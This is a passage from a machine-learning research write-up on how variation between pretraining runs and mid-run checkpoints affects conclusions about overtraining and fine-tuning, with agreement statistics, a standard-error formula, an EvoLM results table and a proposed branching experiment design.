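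Average accuracy was mostly consistent across runs of the same size, but two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in training loss and sharp drops in accuracy. Someone studying one of these runs could easily mistake a training failure for an effect of longer pretraining. The weights of both runs began to behave unusually long before their scores fell, but reliably predicting the final scores required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

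Similar averages can also hide different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On ARC-Easy and SciQ, chance-corrected agreement between runs settled at about 0.5. With four answer options and chance agreement of 25%, two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Results on a few hand-picked questions may therefore not carry over to another run, even when the average does.

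The timing of changes during pretraining also varied between runs. A statistical model sorted the checkpoints into five phases, based on properties of the weights such as their size and spread. The second change of phase came at about step 18,000 in the 160-million-parameter runs, with a standard deviation of 800 steps. In the 410-million-parameter runs, it came at about step 35,000, with a standard deviation of 24,100 steps (about 50 billion tokens), even excluding the two unusual runs. The phases describe the weights rather than any particular ability, but this variation is a reason not to treat a turning point from one run as a fixed property of a model size.

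Larger models also vary with the seed. For Olmo 3 32B, Ai2 ran the 100-billion-token midtraining stage twice with different seeds and averaged the resulting weights. *Olmo 3* reports how much the averaged model improved on each run, and those figures imply that the two runs finished 1.3 points apart on mathematics and about 3 points apart on GSM-Symbolic, another mathematics test. The declines in OLMo-1B that began the debate about overtraining were about that size.

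When compute is limited, extra pretraining runs can be more valuable than extra fine-tuning runs. Let τ be the standard deviation, across pretraining runs, of the true difference between two checkpoints. Let σ be the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint. With m pretraining runs and r fine-tuning runs per checkpoint, the standard error of the average difference is

√(τ²/m + 2σ²/(mr)).

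Suppose τ is 2 points and σ is 1.5 points. Doing fifteen fine-tuning runs per checkpoint from a single pretraining run gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Doing three per checkpoint from each of five pretraining runs reduces it to 1.0 points with the same total number of fine-tuning runs.

*PolyPythias* covers only base models, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuned scores vary between pretraining runs. But its roughly 7,000 public checkpoints would let researchers find out without new pretraining. The 70-million-parameter runs end at more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, beyond the point at which OLMo-1B declined. If a decline after SFT appeared at a similar point in most of the ten runs, an accident in one run couldn't explain it.

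### A stronger experiment

Checkpoints from the middle of a run haven't had a full learning-rate decay, which can change the result of a comparison. *EvoLM* compared 1B models from completed runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. All four models received the same SFT on 100,000 examples. The last two columns give pass@16 on the two easiest levels of MATH.

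| Pretraining | Base average | Level 1 after SFT | Level 2 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, completed run | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 40 billion, completed run | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 20 billion, mid-run checkpoint | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 40 billion, mid-run checkpoint | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Doubling the pretraining seems to make the fine-tuned model worse in the mid-run checkpoints, but it makes almost no difference in the completed runs. This would be hard to predict from the base scores, since each mid-run checkpoint is within 0.4 points of its completed counterpart. The apparent decline may be partly noise, because the scores after SFT are low and pass@1 doesn't fall consistently, but the gap between the mid-run and completed models at 40 billion tokens is much larger.

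A stronger design would branch off from a single long run:

1. Pretrain a model at a constant learning rate on one unchanging mixture in random order, and save checkpoints at about eight points.
2. Copy each checkpoint and lower the copy's learning rate to zero over the same number of tokens, using the same reserved text for every copy.
3. Apply the recipe to each copy at several learning rates, with at least three seeds at each rate, and test the models at several points during fine-tuning.
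4. Report base, target and general scores for every copy, both at a fixed fine-tuning rate and at the best rate for each.
5. Repeat the experiment with new initial weights and a new data order, if only for a small model.

Reserved text ensures that the checkpoints don't differ in their most recent training data. A finished model can get worse simply because its base model did, so the base scores matter. In *PolyPythias*, accuracy fell late in pretraining at every size below 410 million parameters, without any fine-tuning. A study of alignment would need target scores that cover the separate parts of alignability.

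Branching also takes much less compute than pretraining a separate model for each budget. A main run of 1 trillion tokens plus eight branches of 10 billion each totals 1.08 trillion tokens, while eight separate runs ending at the same evenly spaced points would need 4.5 trillion. Fine-tuning each of the eight branches at five learning rates with three seeds would add 120 runs per recipe.

Developers already use parts of this design. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues took checkpoints after 300 billion tokens from four runs with different learning rates, then decayed each learning rate to zero over 50 billion tokens. They repeated the test on two of the runs after 1 and 2 trillion tokens. Even 50 billion tokens per branch can take too much compute for a large model. Ai2 instead averaged the weights of four checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, to monitor Olmo 3 32B during pretraining. Researchers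 would need to check that such averages respond to fine-tuning as decayed models do before using them in a checkpoint comparison.

Researchers should also fine-tune the original, undecayed checkpoints, so they can compare early and late checkpoints, each with and without decay. If only the late, decayed model forgot much more, the damage would come from the combination of long pretraining and decay, and researchers couldn't properly assign a fixed share of it to either one.
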